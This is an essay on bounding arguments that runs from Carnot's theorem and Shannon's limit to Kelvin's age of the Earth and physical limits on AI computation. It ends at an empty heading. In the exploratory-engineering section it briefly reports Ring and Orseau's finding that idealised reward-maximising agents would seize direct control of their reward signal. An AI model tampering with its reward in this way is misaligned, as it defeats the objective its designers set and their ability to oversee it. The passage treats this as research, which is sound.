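# Bounding arguments about AI mechanisms not yet invented

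## What is a bounding argument?

A bounding argument limits what any system in a class can or must do, without describing how the system works. For example, physicists can rule out perpetual motion machines without studying their designs, because every such machine would violate the conservation of energy. Researchers and forecasters apply the same kind of reasoning to artificial intelligence, where the systems of most interest do not exist yet and nobody knows how they will work.

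*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to reduce uncertainty about superintelligence, which it defines as AI that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually every task. The first is to extrapolate from today's systems, though superintelligence may turn out quite different from the extrapolation. The second is to bound superintelligence from above by working out the theoretical limit of machine intelligence, which the paper takes to be AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer can run.

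In symbols, an upper bound has this form:

> For every mechanism M in class C, Q(M) ≤ B.

A bounding argument aims to show that, for every mechanism in a class C, a quantity Q, such as speed or energy use, cannot exceed a value B. A mechanism is the design by which a system gets its results. For an AI system, that means its architecture, training method and algorithms. The argument can also set a lower bound, a value that Q cannot fall below. Such an argument is difficult to make because C includes mechanisms that nobody has thought of, so it may use only what all members of C have in common.

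### Carnot's theorem

The classic example comes from Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, whose *Reflections on the motive power of heat* (1824) set out a general theory of heat engines. These engines were already very important to industry, but physicists understood very little about them. Carnot wanted principles that applied "not only to steam-engines, but to all imaginable heat-engines". The philosopher of science Norton (2022), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, calls that goal audacious and credits its success to one strange idea, the reversible process, which is so finely balanced that it could equally well run backwards. No real engine is reversible, but Carnot needed the idea only as a standard for comparison.

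A heat engine takes in heat from something hot, turns part of it into work and gives up the rest to something cold. Its efficiency is the work divided by the heat taken in. In its modern form the theorem is:

> efficiency ≤ 1 − Tc/Th

Here Th and Tc are the temperatures of the hot and cold sides in kelvins. The coal-fired power station at West Thurrock in England used steam at 565 °C (838 K) and cooling at 25 °C (298 K). The maximum efficiency of any heat engine working between those temperatures is 1 − 298/838, or 64.4%.

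To see why, suppose an inventor announces an engine that reaches 70% there.

1. For every 100 joules of heat that it takes from the hot side, the new engine makes 70 joules of work and releases 30 joules to the cold side.
2. Use those 70 joules to drive a reversible engine backwards, as a heat pump. Running forwards, an engine with 64.4% efficiency needs 108.7 joules of heat to make 70 joules of work. Running backwards, it uses 70 joules of work to draw 38.7 joules from the cold side and deliver 108.7 to the hot side.
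3. Add up the two machines. The hot side has gained 8.7 joules, the cold side has lost 8.7, and nobody has supplied any work from outside.
4. Heat does not pass from cold to hot with no other effect. That is the second law of thermodynamics, so the inventor's engine cannot exist.

The proof describes the new engine only by three amounts of energy, so it applies whether the engine runs on air, magnets or a substance that chemists have yet to discover. The figure of 64.4% does not depend on the design of the reversible engine either. If two reversible engines working between the same temperatures differed in efficiency, the more efficient one could drive the other backwards and break the second law in the same way. All such engines therefore have the same efficiency, which can depend only on the two temperatures. On the absolute scale, it is 1 − Tc/Th.

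### Ceilings, floors, examples and estimates

The same theorem gives a lower bound on waste heat. Any engine working between West Thurrock's temperatures must release to the cold side at least 35.6% of the heat it takes in, however well it is built.

An existence proof is a working example that shows something is possible. The West Thurrock power station turned about 36% of its heat into work, so the best achievable efficiency at those temperatures is at least that high. Carnot's theorem sets an upper limit of 64%, so the best achievable efficiency lies between the two figures. A single engine that reached 65% at those temperatures would refute the theorem, but repeated failures to reach 50% would not prove that 50% is impossible.

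To forecast a typical engine's efficiency, an engineer needs an estimate rather than a ceiling or an example. Physicists have a simple one, usually credited to Curzon and Ahlborn (1975). An engine run for maximum power, with heat crossing into and out of it at a finite rate, should have an efficiency of about 1 − √(Tc/Th). For West Thurrock that gives 40%, near the true 36%. For a Canadian nuclear plant with a hot side at 300 °C it gives 28%, and the plant reached about 30%. Physicists did not reject the formula over this two-point error, but if the plant had exceeded its Carnot ceiling of 48% by the same amount, the result would have cast doubt on the second law of thermodynamics. Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI forecasting, draws the same distinction between "bounding" and "pinpointing".

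### Four questions to ask of any bound

To evaluate a bounding argument, we can ask whether its premises are true, whether its scope includes the future system, whether it limits the quantity people care about, and whether it is tight, meaning that real systems can come close to the bound. Carnot's theorem is one of the best bounds we have, and even it has difficulty meeting each of these criteria.

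Carnot's own premises were partly false. Physicists of the 1820s took heat to be caloric, a fluid that nothing could create or destroy, and Carnot reasoned on that basis. *2024 'Key Reflections' on the 1824 Sadi Carnot's 'Reflexions'* (2025) points out that Joule and others established the equivalence of heat and work only in the 1840s. Carnot had doubts at the time. *A critique of Sadi Carnot's work* (2013) quotes his description of the theory of heat as a foundation that "does not appear to be of unquestionable solidity". A false premise does not make a conclusion false, but it removes the reason for believing it. The bound survived because later physicists could rebuild the proof on the second law. That was partly luck, since nobody in 1824 could have known that they would find a better proof.

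A bound can also be true but not apply to a particular machine. Carnot's theorem limits heat engines, and its formula allows no work from an engine whose parts are all at one temperature. Fuel cells can produce useful power under that condition, but they do not violate the theorem, because they are not heat engines: they turn chemical energy into electricity without first making heat. The second law limits them too, through a different formula. Anyone in 1824 who read the theorem as a limit on every method of getting work from fuel would have been wrong.

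A useful bounding argument must also limit the quantity in question. Carnot's theorem limits an engine's efficiency, but not how many engines a country can build, how cheaply it can build them, or how they will affect its economy. The physical and mathematical limits on AI often have the same defect. Genewein and colleagues list several, including the speed of light and the limits of computability, and concede that the list does not easily settle whether a superintelligence could do some particular thing, such as "curing" ageing. The speed of light limits signals in every future machine, but knowing this does little to answer such a question.

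The steam engines of Carnot's day turned only a few per cent of their heat into work, although steam at 150 °C and a condenser at 40 °C would have allowed 26%. The bound was loose, and an engineer who used it to predict the next year's engine would have guessed far too high. Later engines came closer to their limits, but engineers also raised the limits by using hotter steam, which increases Th. For the best available engine, the same formula, 1 − Tc/Th, once gave a limit of about a quarter and later gave nearly two thirds. Many bounds on AI also depend on an input that people can increase.

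### Popper's objection

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, and inventing a new AI design is part of that growth. He was arguing against historicism, the belief that history follows laws that can be used to forecast its course. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives Marx's prediction that capitalism must give way to communism as a leading example. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* sets out the argument as Popper put it in 1957: the growth of human knowledge strongly influences history, and no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow, so nobody can predict the future course of history, and a science that tries to has the wrong aim.

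The argument depends on the second step. Popper defended it briefly by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". By this reasoning, an AI researcher who could write down the learning algorithm of 2040 in full would already have invented it, so it would not be an invention of 2040. Popper accepted that his remark was not a proof, and worked out a longer argument that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

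Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the short version of Popper's argument is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people do not know now, then nobody knows it now, but this does not show that any such knowledge is coming. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will miss some exam questions because nobody can know the answers they do not know. The objection is logically fair, but it makes little practical difference for AI, where new methods keep arriving and hardly anyone expects them to stop. The article also concedes that unforeseen discoveries will probably continue to shape history.

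Bounds also escape because they do not predict a discovery. Carnot's successors did not have to anticipate the steam turbine to prove that no heat engine between 838 K and 298 K exceeds 64.4% efficiency. Popper himself wrote in 1944 that every natural law amounts to a prohibition, and gave the example "You cannot build a machine which is a hundred per cent efficient" (quoted in Miller, 2007, *Putting Science to Work*). Miller, who was Popper's student, goes further and holds that theory can only rule out designs for an engineer, never supply one. Crease (2007), in *No-way physics*, would confine Popper's point to a small group of principles, including the first two laws of thermodynamics, which have the form "That cannot happen". He says most laws of physics instead describe what will happen if one does a certain thing. On either view, we can know today that there is something no engine can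 do, even though we do not yet know most of the engines this covers.

Popper's argument never covered conditional predictions such as bounds. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his statement that the argument applies only so far as the growth of knowledge may influence events. But the premises of a bound are themselves knowledge, and they can change in ways nobody can list in advance. Physicists might revise a law or, much more often, an inventor finds a machine outside the class the bound covers, as with the fuel cell.

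### Exploratory engineering

Carnot-type bounds show what is impossible, but a bounding argument can also show what is possible. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for work on nanotechnology, gave the name "exploratory engineering" to research showing that known physical law permits a device nobody can yet make. Vladimir_Nesov writes in *Exploratory Engineering* that a standard engineering design leads to a product, while an exploratory design leads to an understanding of what future manufacturing could produce.

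Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on rockets is one of the best examples. The speed a rocket gains equals its exhaust speed times the natural logarithm of its fuelled mass divided by its empty mass. Leaving the Earth takes about 11.2 km/s. With modern values, hydrogen and oxygen leave the nozzle at about 4.5 km/s, so the fuelled rocket must weigh about 12 times as much as the empty one, ignoring losses to air and gravity, which is hard but conceivable. Gunpowder, at about 1 km/s, would need a ratio of more than 70,000. Tsiolkovsky could therefore conclude, 41 years before any rocket reached space, that liquid fuel could power a rocket off the Earth and gunpowder could not, without predicting who would build the rocket or when.

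*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, cites this case along with Arthur C. Clarke's proposal for communications satellites, which came about 19 years early. Epoch AI admits that it picked successes and that the record might look much worse if all the failed attempts were visible. This caveat matters because a design on paper can overlook a step that turns out to be impossible, in which case it proves nothing. Building a working machine tests for such oversights.

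The institute also makes an argument that doesn't require a model of superintelligence. If someone shows that a billion AIs, each as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion much smarter AIs could build it too, however they work. This sets only a lower bound on what the smarter AIs can do, because they might succeed even if the human-level AIs would fail.

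Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in Artificial Intelligence*, applied the method to AI safety. They proposed studying broad classes of future agents through their mathematical structure, whereas engineers test and verify particular systems that already exist. They admitted that this stretched Drexler's term, and it does, since the results are mostly of the "for every" kind. One of their examples is a 2011 paper by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, which analysed idealised agents that maximise a reward signal and showed that several kinds would take direct control of the signal instead of earning it in the intended way. A year later Hibbard showed that this can be avoided if the agent has some prior knowledge of its environment and its designers replace the external reward with a utility function defined over the agent's own model of the world. Such an agent falls outside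 the class that Ring and Orseau considered, so their result still holds but does not apply to it.

### Measuring computation

In bounds on AI, the quantity Q or the input that limits it is very often an amount of computation. The usual unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single piece of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s, which is easy to confuse with FLOP in print, means operations per second and describes the speed of a chip or data centre.

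Training compute is the total number of operations that developers use to train a model. If 10,000 chips each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second for 100 days, the training compute is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations (FLOP). Developers do this computation once. Running the finished model takes further computation each time someone uses it.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Genewein and colleagues report that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network of 2012, has fallen about threefold a year, and they cite a newer estimate of about sixfold a year for modern AI models. A result that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP in four years at the slower rate, and about 8 × 10²¹ at the faster one.

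Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from algorithmic progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate yearly growth in the total effective compute available by multiplying three factors: 1.5 for better hardware per dollar, 2.5 for rising investment and 3 for better algorithms. They round the product, 11.25, down to tenfold a year and call this conservative. Only the first two factors add physical operations, so a bound on the number of FLOP a data centre can perform does not limit the third. Turning that bound into a bound on capability requires a separate argument about how far algorithms can improve.

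## How have bounding arguments fared in older sciences?

Carnot's theorem has held for two centuries, but bounds in other fields have a mixed record. Engineers have never beaten Shannon's limit on communication, but they got past two limits in optics and solar power by building devices that the limits did not cover. Kelvin's limit on the age of the Earth and Newcomb's case against the aeroplane were wrong. These cases are famous partly because their outcomes were so striking, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often bounding arguments fail. They are more useful for showing which part of an argument failed.

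### Shannon's channel capacity

Every telephone line and radio link has some noise, which corrupts part of what people send. A sender can repeat the message to reduce errors, but repetition takes time. One might therefore expect that making errors vanishingly rare would slow the useful data rate to nothing. Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), proved that this is false. Each channel has a fixed rate, its capacity, and at any rate below capacity a suitable code can make errors as rare as the sender likes. Above capacity no code can. For a channel with the common kind of noise called white thermal noise, the capacity is:

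> C = W log₂(1 + P/N)

Here C is in bits per second, W is the channel's bandwidth in hertz, and P and N are the average powers of the signal and the noise. A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 Hz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise has a capacity of about 29,900 bits per second.

The bound covers every code, including codes that nobody had invented in 1948. Shannon defined capacity as the maximum amount, per second, by which the received signal can reduce a listener's uncertainty about the signal that was sent. No encoding by the sender or processing by the receiver can increase this maximum, and the proof uses no other fact about the code.

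Shannon also proved that the bound is tight, without constructing a good code. He averaged the error rate over a huge collection of random codes and showed that the average was tiny. At least one code in the collection must do as well as the average, but the proof does not identify it, and Shannon conceded that following the method was "generally impractical". Engineers therefore knew what performance was possible decades before they could design codes that achieved it.

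*Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006) describes what happened next. Sending bits without a code, at an error rate of one in 100,000, takes about six times the signal power that Shannon's limit requires. For the first few decades, most coding theorists worked on algebraic codes, which never closed the gap. Turbo codes, which Claude Berrou and colleagues introduced in 1993, needed about 17% more power than the minimum. Researchers then returned to a family of codes that Robert Gallager had developed by the early 1960s, after largely forgetting them for more than 30 years. In simulations, one of these codes needed less than 1% more power than the minimum.

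No code has beaten Shannon's limit, but data rates kept rising because engineers moved to channels with far more bandwidth, such as optical fibre. A forecaster in 1948 could have used Shannon's formula to correctly predict the most any future code could achieve on a given telephone line, but not how fast people would communicate in 2006.

### Solar cells and microscopes

A standard solar cell has a single junction between two layers of semiconductor. The semiconductor has a band gap, which is the least energy that a particle of light (a photon) needs to free an electron in it. A photon with less energy than the gap frees no electron, while a photon with more frees one and the excess energy turns into heat. A material with a small gap therefore absorbs more photons but wastes more of the energy in each.

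Shockley and Queisser (1961), in *Detailed Balance Limit of Efficiency of p-n Junction Solar Cells*, calculated the best possible compromise for an ideal cell, in which freed electrons are lost only by giving their energy back as light. This loss is physically unavoidable. EE World's *Measuring efficiency in solar photovoltaic cells* puts the maximum efficiency at about 33.7%, for a band gap of 1.34 electronvolts (eV).

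Engineers exceeded this figure by stacking junctions. The top layer has a large gap and absorbs the energetic photons, and the layers below absorb the rest. A 2.5 eV photon wastes 1.16 eV in a cell with a 1.34 eV gap, but only 0.6 eV in a top layer with a 1.9 eV gap. In 2022 researchers at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory reported a three-junction cell that converted 39.5% of ordinary sunlight. This does not contradict Shockley and Queisser, because the title of their paper limits the claim to single junctions. Their limit is still a good benchmark for single-junction cells, and the *Detailed Balance (DB) Charts* from the Dutch research institute AMOLF, updated in July 2026, compare record cells with it.

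A bound with a wider scope was already available. The Sun's surface is at about 5,800 K, so Carnot's formula limits the efficiency of turning its heat into work to about 95% with surroundings at 300 K. This limit applies to solar cells with any number of junctions, but it would have been a poor guide to the efficiency of solar cells in 2022. Widening the scope of a bound often makes it looser.

Microscopes followed a similar course. In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe showed that a light microscope cannot separate two points closer together than about:

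> d = λ/(2 NA)

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, depends on the range of angles from which the lens collects light. For green light of 500 nanometres and an excellent lens with a numerical aperture of 1.4, the limit is about 180 nanometres, which is larger than many viruses and nearly all proteins.

Abbe's limit applies when neighbouring points shine at the same time and their blurred images overlap. One kind of super-resolution microscopy avoids this by attaching fluorescent molecules to the specimen and switching on only a few at a time. Each molecule still makes a blur about 200 nanometres wide, but a computer can locate the centre of an isolated blur much more precisely. The error is roughly the width divided by the square root of the number of photons, so 400 photons give an error of about 10 nanometres. Thousands of exposures combine into a picture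 that shows details Abbe's limit seemed to rule out, although light still diffracts as he described. Eric Betzig, Stefan Hell and William Moerner shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this and related methods.

The American astronomer Simon Newcomb applied such a limit too broadly in *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901). He noted correctly that the nature of light limits the microscope, but then wrote that a single molecule "could never be made known to us by any process whatever". Abbe had not shown that his limit applied to every process, and super-resolution microscopes work by detecting single molecules.

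### Kelvin's age of the Earth

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, helped to found thermodynamics and used it to limit the age of the Earth, at a time when many geologists set no limit at all. Kelvin supposed that the Earth had begun as molten rock, had solidified at a uniform high temperature and had since cooled as a rigid solid, by conduction alone. Miners knew that rock gets warmer with depth. In a body cooling as Kelvin supposed, the cold outer skin thickens over time, so the temperature rises less steeply with depth as the body ages. The steepness therefore gives the age:

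> t = T²/(πκG²)

T is how much hotter the rock initially was than the surface, G is the rise in temperature per unit of depth today, and κ (the thermal diffusivity) describes how quickly heat spreads through rock. In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth* (1862), Kelvin took T as 7,000 °F (about 3,890 °C) and G as 1 °F per 50 feet (about 36.5 °C per kilometre). With κ at about 37 square metres a year, the age comes to 98 million years.

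Kelvin admitted that "we are very ignorant" of how rock behaves at high temperatures, so he gave a wide range for when the Earth solidified. He estimated that this happened at least 20 million years ago, or the ground would be warmer than it is, and at most 400 million years ago, or the temperature would rise with depth more slowly than even the lowest measured rate.

Over the next decades the estimate became more precise but less accurate. Laboratory work showed that typical basalt melts at about 1,200 °C, far below Kelvin's figure, and the calculated age depends on the square of that temperature. In 1893 the American geologist Clarence King used the new data, with an allowance for pressure, to reach 24 million years. Kelvin gave nearly the same figure in an 1895 letter, reprinted in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin's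 inputs don't explain the error, because his calculation still gives only 24 to 96 million years with the best modern inputs, according to American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007).

John Perry, an engineer and former assistant of Kelvin's, found the problem in 1894 and published it the next year. If heat moves more easily deep in the Earth than near the surface, the interior keeps supplying heat to the outer layer, and the cold skin stops thickening. Perry considered a solid lid 50 kilometres thick over a fluid interior that convection keeps well mixed. He found that, in this model, the measured warmth of the ground was consistent with any age up to 2 or 3 billion years.

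A rough calculation reproduces the figure. At the start, the temperature differs by 3,890 °C across a 50-kilometre lid, or 78 °C per kilometre. This gradient falls to 36.5 °C per kilometre only when the interior has cooled to about 1,825 °C above the surface temperature. The Earth's volume divided by its surface area is about 2,100 kilometres, so each patch of lid has to carry away more than half the heat in a column of hot material that deep. With Kelvin's value of κ, that takes about 2.2 billion years.

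Kelvin did not accept this. Perry had also suggested that rock might conduct heat better when hot, and Kelvin challenged that with experiments. The conductivity of basalt and marble hardly changed with temperature, and rock salt, quartz and another mineral conducted less well when hot. *On the Age of the World* (1895), a geologist's response published that year, concluded from the results that there was almost certainly no evidence for Perry's hypothesis about conductivity. But Kelvin's upper limit required that nothing carry heat through the interior faster than conduction in cold rock, and he had ruled out only one way that heat could move faster.

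Kelvin had a reason to dismiss convection too, since the tides showed that the Earth is as rigid as steel. Perry replied that rock might be rigid for hours yet flow over a billion years, and compared it to cobbler's wax. Kelvin himself liked to show audiences a slab of such wax, through which bullets sank and corks rose over several months.

American Scientist argues that Kelvin's ignorance of radioactive heating, which most popular accounts blame for his error, made almost no difference to his result. Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde showed in 1903 that radioactivity is a source of heat. It supplies about half the heat now leaving the Earth, but the sources are spread through a mantle 2,900 kilometres thick. In Kelvin's model, conduction draws heat from only the outer 100 kilometres or so in 100 million years, and that layer holds about 5% of the mantle's volume. Adding radioactivity to a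 rigid Earth therefore barely changes the estimate of its age, whereas adding convection raises it to billions of years even without radioactivity. The argument is convincing because anyone can check it by changing one premise at a time.

A then-unknown source of energy, nuclear fusion, did invalidate Kelvin's separate estimate of the Sun's age. He had calculated that the energy released as the Sun's matter fell together could keep it shining for no more than 100 million years. In *Lord Kelvin's Address on the Age of the Earth* (1899), the American geologist Chamberlin asked whether atoms might hold enormous energies that conditions at the Sun's centre could release, and warned against "an elaborate and elegant mathematical process built upon unfortified premises". He could not have predicted fusion, but he recognised that Kelvin's limit depended on no such energy source remaining to be discovered.

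### Newcomb and the flying machine

Newcomb's article on airships contains a short mathematical argument against aeroplanes. If two flying machines have the same shape but one is twice as long, wide and high, the larger has 2³ = 8 times the volume, and so 8 times the weight, but only 2² = 4 times the wing area. Each square metre of its wing must therefore carry twice the load. Newcomb concluded that the first successful flyer would be the work of a watchmaker and would carry "nothing heavier than an insect", and that a machine able to carry a man would require "some new metal or some new force". As further evidence, he cited the condor as the largest flying animal, and it is much lighter than a man.

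The geometry is correct. *The Prospects for Flying*, a newspaper summary of another article by Newcomb, called the cube rule "a law of nature which we are bound to accept". But the rule limits wing area per unit of weight, and a machine needs enough lift to fly, which also depends on speed. Lift rises with the square of speed, so a wing can carry twice the load per square metre by moving 1.41 times as fast.

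Going faster takes more power, so if drag stays in proportion to weight, the larger machine needs about 11 times (8 × 1.41) the power of the smaller one. Newcomb reckoned that an engine scaled up in the same way would give between 4 and 8 times the power. The difficulty he found was real, because larger machines do need engines that produce more power for their weight. His argument didn't establish the size at which this difficulty becomes impossible to overcome. It showed that flight gets harder as machines grow, but the limit could have been the weight of a fly or of a loaded airliner.

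The difficulty was also shrinking as Newcomb wrote. Octave Chanute, an engineer and historian of early flight quoted in Today in Science History, noted that petrol engines had been growing lighter and more efficient. In December 1903, 27 months after Newcomb's article appeared, the Wright brothers flew a machine that weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot. They had built it from spruce, cotton cloth and wire, and fitted it with a petrol engine. Its two thin wings, braced with struts and wires, gave it the stiffness that Newcomb had expected only from an unknown metal.

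Newcomb made the claim more strongly elsewhere. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quotes him as saying it was fully demonstrated that no combination of known substances, machines and forces could produce a practicable machine for long flights. The Wrights refuted this with materials and an engine of known kinds, so the claim was false even with its seemingly sensible restriction to what was known, which left room for new discoveries. Newcomb had shown that one design does not scale well, but he drew a conclusion about every combination of parts.

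### Four ways a bound fails

Each of the four questions put to Carnot's theorem has a matching way for a bound to fail, and these cases supply an example of each:

1. A premise is false. Kelvin treated the Earth's interior as a rigid solid. Such a premise can be hard to notice, because it may enter as a simplification that makes the equations solvable and not as a claim that anyone set out to defend.
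2. The scope is too narrow. The limits for single-junction cells and ordinary light microscopes were correct, but people wanted electricity and sharp images and did not mind which device supplied them. The more ways there are to reach a goal, the less a limit on one of them matters.
3. The bound limits the wrong quantity. Newcomb limited wing area per unit of weight when the question was whether a machine could lift a person. The two are related, and this made the substitution easy to miss.
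4. People treat a loose bound as if it settled a practical question. In 1865 Kelvin argued that the Earth could not have been losing heat at its present rate for 20 billion years. By the calculation in *William Thomson, Baron Kelvin of Largs (1824-1907)*, that much heat would more than melt a mass of surface rock as large as the whole Earth. The conclusion was true, and Kelvin offered it as a refutation of geologists who believed in slow, uniform change. But when he pressed the geologist Andrew Ramsay two years later, Ramsay was content with 10 billion years, which the limit allowed.

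A false premise is the most serious of these four mistakes because it can make the bound itself false. In the other three cases, the bound may be true, but someone draws the wrong conclusion from it.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Kelvin's contemporaries could not be sure that his premises were false, but they could have asked how likely it was. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for this. They were concerned with safety studies that put the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion or less. Such a figure is the probability of the catastrophe if the study's argument is sound, and the argument may not be. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

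> P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The first term is the study's own figure, multiplied by the chance that the study is right. The second is the chance that the study is wrong, multiplied by the probability of the event in that case.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion (10⁻⁹). The argument looks very solid, so we give it only one chance in a thousand of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, we think disaster unlikely and put its chance at one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is sound and the disaster happens is 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, or just under 10⁻⁹. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Reducing the report's figure tenfold would hardly change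 the total.

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, particle physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. If the chance of disaster given an error were one in a thousand, this would add 3 × 10⁻⁶ to the risk, about 1,500 times the published limit.

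The analysis was flawed because it relied on the Earth and the stars having survived natural collisions of the same kind. People could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived, however dangerous such collisions were. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, below 10⁻¹² per year. The original analysis had therefore not understated the risk, but nobody knew that during those five years.

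*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. If the chance of a flaw in the argument were only one in a billion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a billion, the possibility of a flaw would contribute 10⁻¹⁸ to the probability of disaster. That is 10²² times Mangano's figure. No human argument is reliable enough to justify a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ by itself.

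Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They separate three sources of error: the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculation. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Ord and colleagues count Kelvin's error as a failure of theory, because nobody then knew of radioactivity. If Perry was right about where the error lay, it was a failure of the model, since physicists already understood convection.

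When a bound rules out X, P(X|A) is zero and only the second term remains. A geologist in 1895 might have given Kelvin's model a 10% chance of being wrong and, if it was wrong, given the Earth an even chance of being older than 400 million years. That geologist should have put the probability that the Earth was older than 400 million years at 5%, not zero.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not make everything look dangerous. No argument can prove beyond all doubt that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, but they see no plausible mechanism connecting the two, so not dropping it is just as likely to destroy the world and the risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own reasoning. If that reasoning has a 90% chance of being wrong, and one should then believe the report's 10⁻⁹, the estimate in the first example is still about 10⁻⁷. Choosing a value for P(X|not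 A) is harder. They admit that for the Large Hadron Collider "we really have very little idea" what it should be, so the formula is better for exposing overconfidence than for producing a final number.

A second, independent argument for the same bound helps because both would have to fail. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider combined arguments in this way. It argued that any black holes the collider produced would evaporate, that stable ones would be unlikely to shed their electric charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

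But two arguments can agree and both be wrong. In 1893, King wrote that the fit between his estimate of the Earth's age, 24 million years, and the 15 or 20 million that physicists had estimated for the Sun "certainly strengthens the physical case". Both estimates were too low, the Earth's because its interior convects and the Sun's because it runs on fusion.

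## How much computation do the laws of physics allow?

Every computer is a physical object that uses energy, takes up space and needs time for signals to cross it. From these facts physicists have derived limits for computers of any design, much as Carnot did for heat engines. The most general limits are at least a million times higher than what today's machines achieve, so they rule out very little that anyone forecasts for the next few decades. Engineers have estimated much lower limits for the kind of chip now in use. These could begin to matter in the 2030s, but they don't apply to every kind of chip.

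### Erasing information

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that a computer must release at least this much heat for each bit of information it erases:

> E ≥ kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature (300 K) the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule allows at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) explains why erasing a bit can produce heat. The microscopic laws of physics never turn two different states into the same state. An erased bit ends up as 0 whether it began as 0 or 1, so the difference between the two cases must survive somewhere else. If no other part of the computer records it, it goes into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

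The limit assumes that the computer reuses its memory. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) points out that a machine can copy data into blank memory while releasing arbitrarily little heat, because the copying destroys no information. The limit applies only when the blank memory runs out and the machine has to erase something.

Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, reports that experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (2026) cites a high-precision test from 2014. Hardware is also getting closer to the limit. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, describes a superconducting memory bit that, at −269 °C, uses an estimated five times the minimum energy to flip.

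The room-temperature limit still applies to a cooled device once the energy for refrigeration is counted. kT ln 2 is about 70 times smaller at that temperature, but a refrigerator has to move the heat back up to room temperature. By Carnot's theorem, the least work this takes brings the total back to exactly kT ln 2 at room temperature. Real refrigerators need more work than that, and Amir notes that refrigeration considerably shrinks the device's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

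### What one gigawatt allows

The largest AI data centres now draw power on the scale of a gigawatt, or 10⁹ joules per second. Erasing a bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a gigawatt allows at most about 3.5 × 10²⁹ bit erasures per second.

For comparison, Forethought's research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) put AI chips at about 10¹³ FLOP per joule in March 2025. Their energy efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years, according to figures in Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023). At that rate, a chip of late 2026 would do about 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. A one-gigawatt supply would then support about 1.6 × 10²² FLOP/s, if all the power went to the chips and they ran at full speed.

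The two results differ by a factor of about 20 million, but one counts bit erasures and the other counts FLOP. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and puts out 8, so an ordinary chip erases at least 8 bits, plus some intermediate results. Forethought allows for about 10 erasures per FLOP, which lowers the limit to about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. On that estimate, today's chips are about two million times below the limit.

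The conversion from erasures to FLOP is only a convention, because the number of erasures per FLOP depends on the number format and the circuit, and can in principle fall to zero. Ho and colleagues estimate that a very economical circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which about 30 switch in each multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock cycle.

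### Energy and speed

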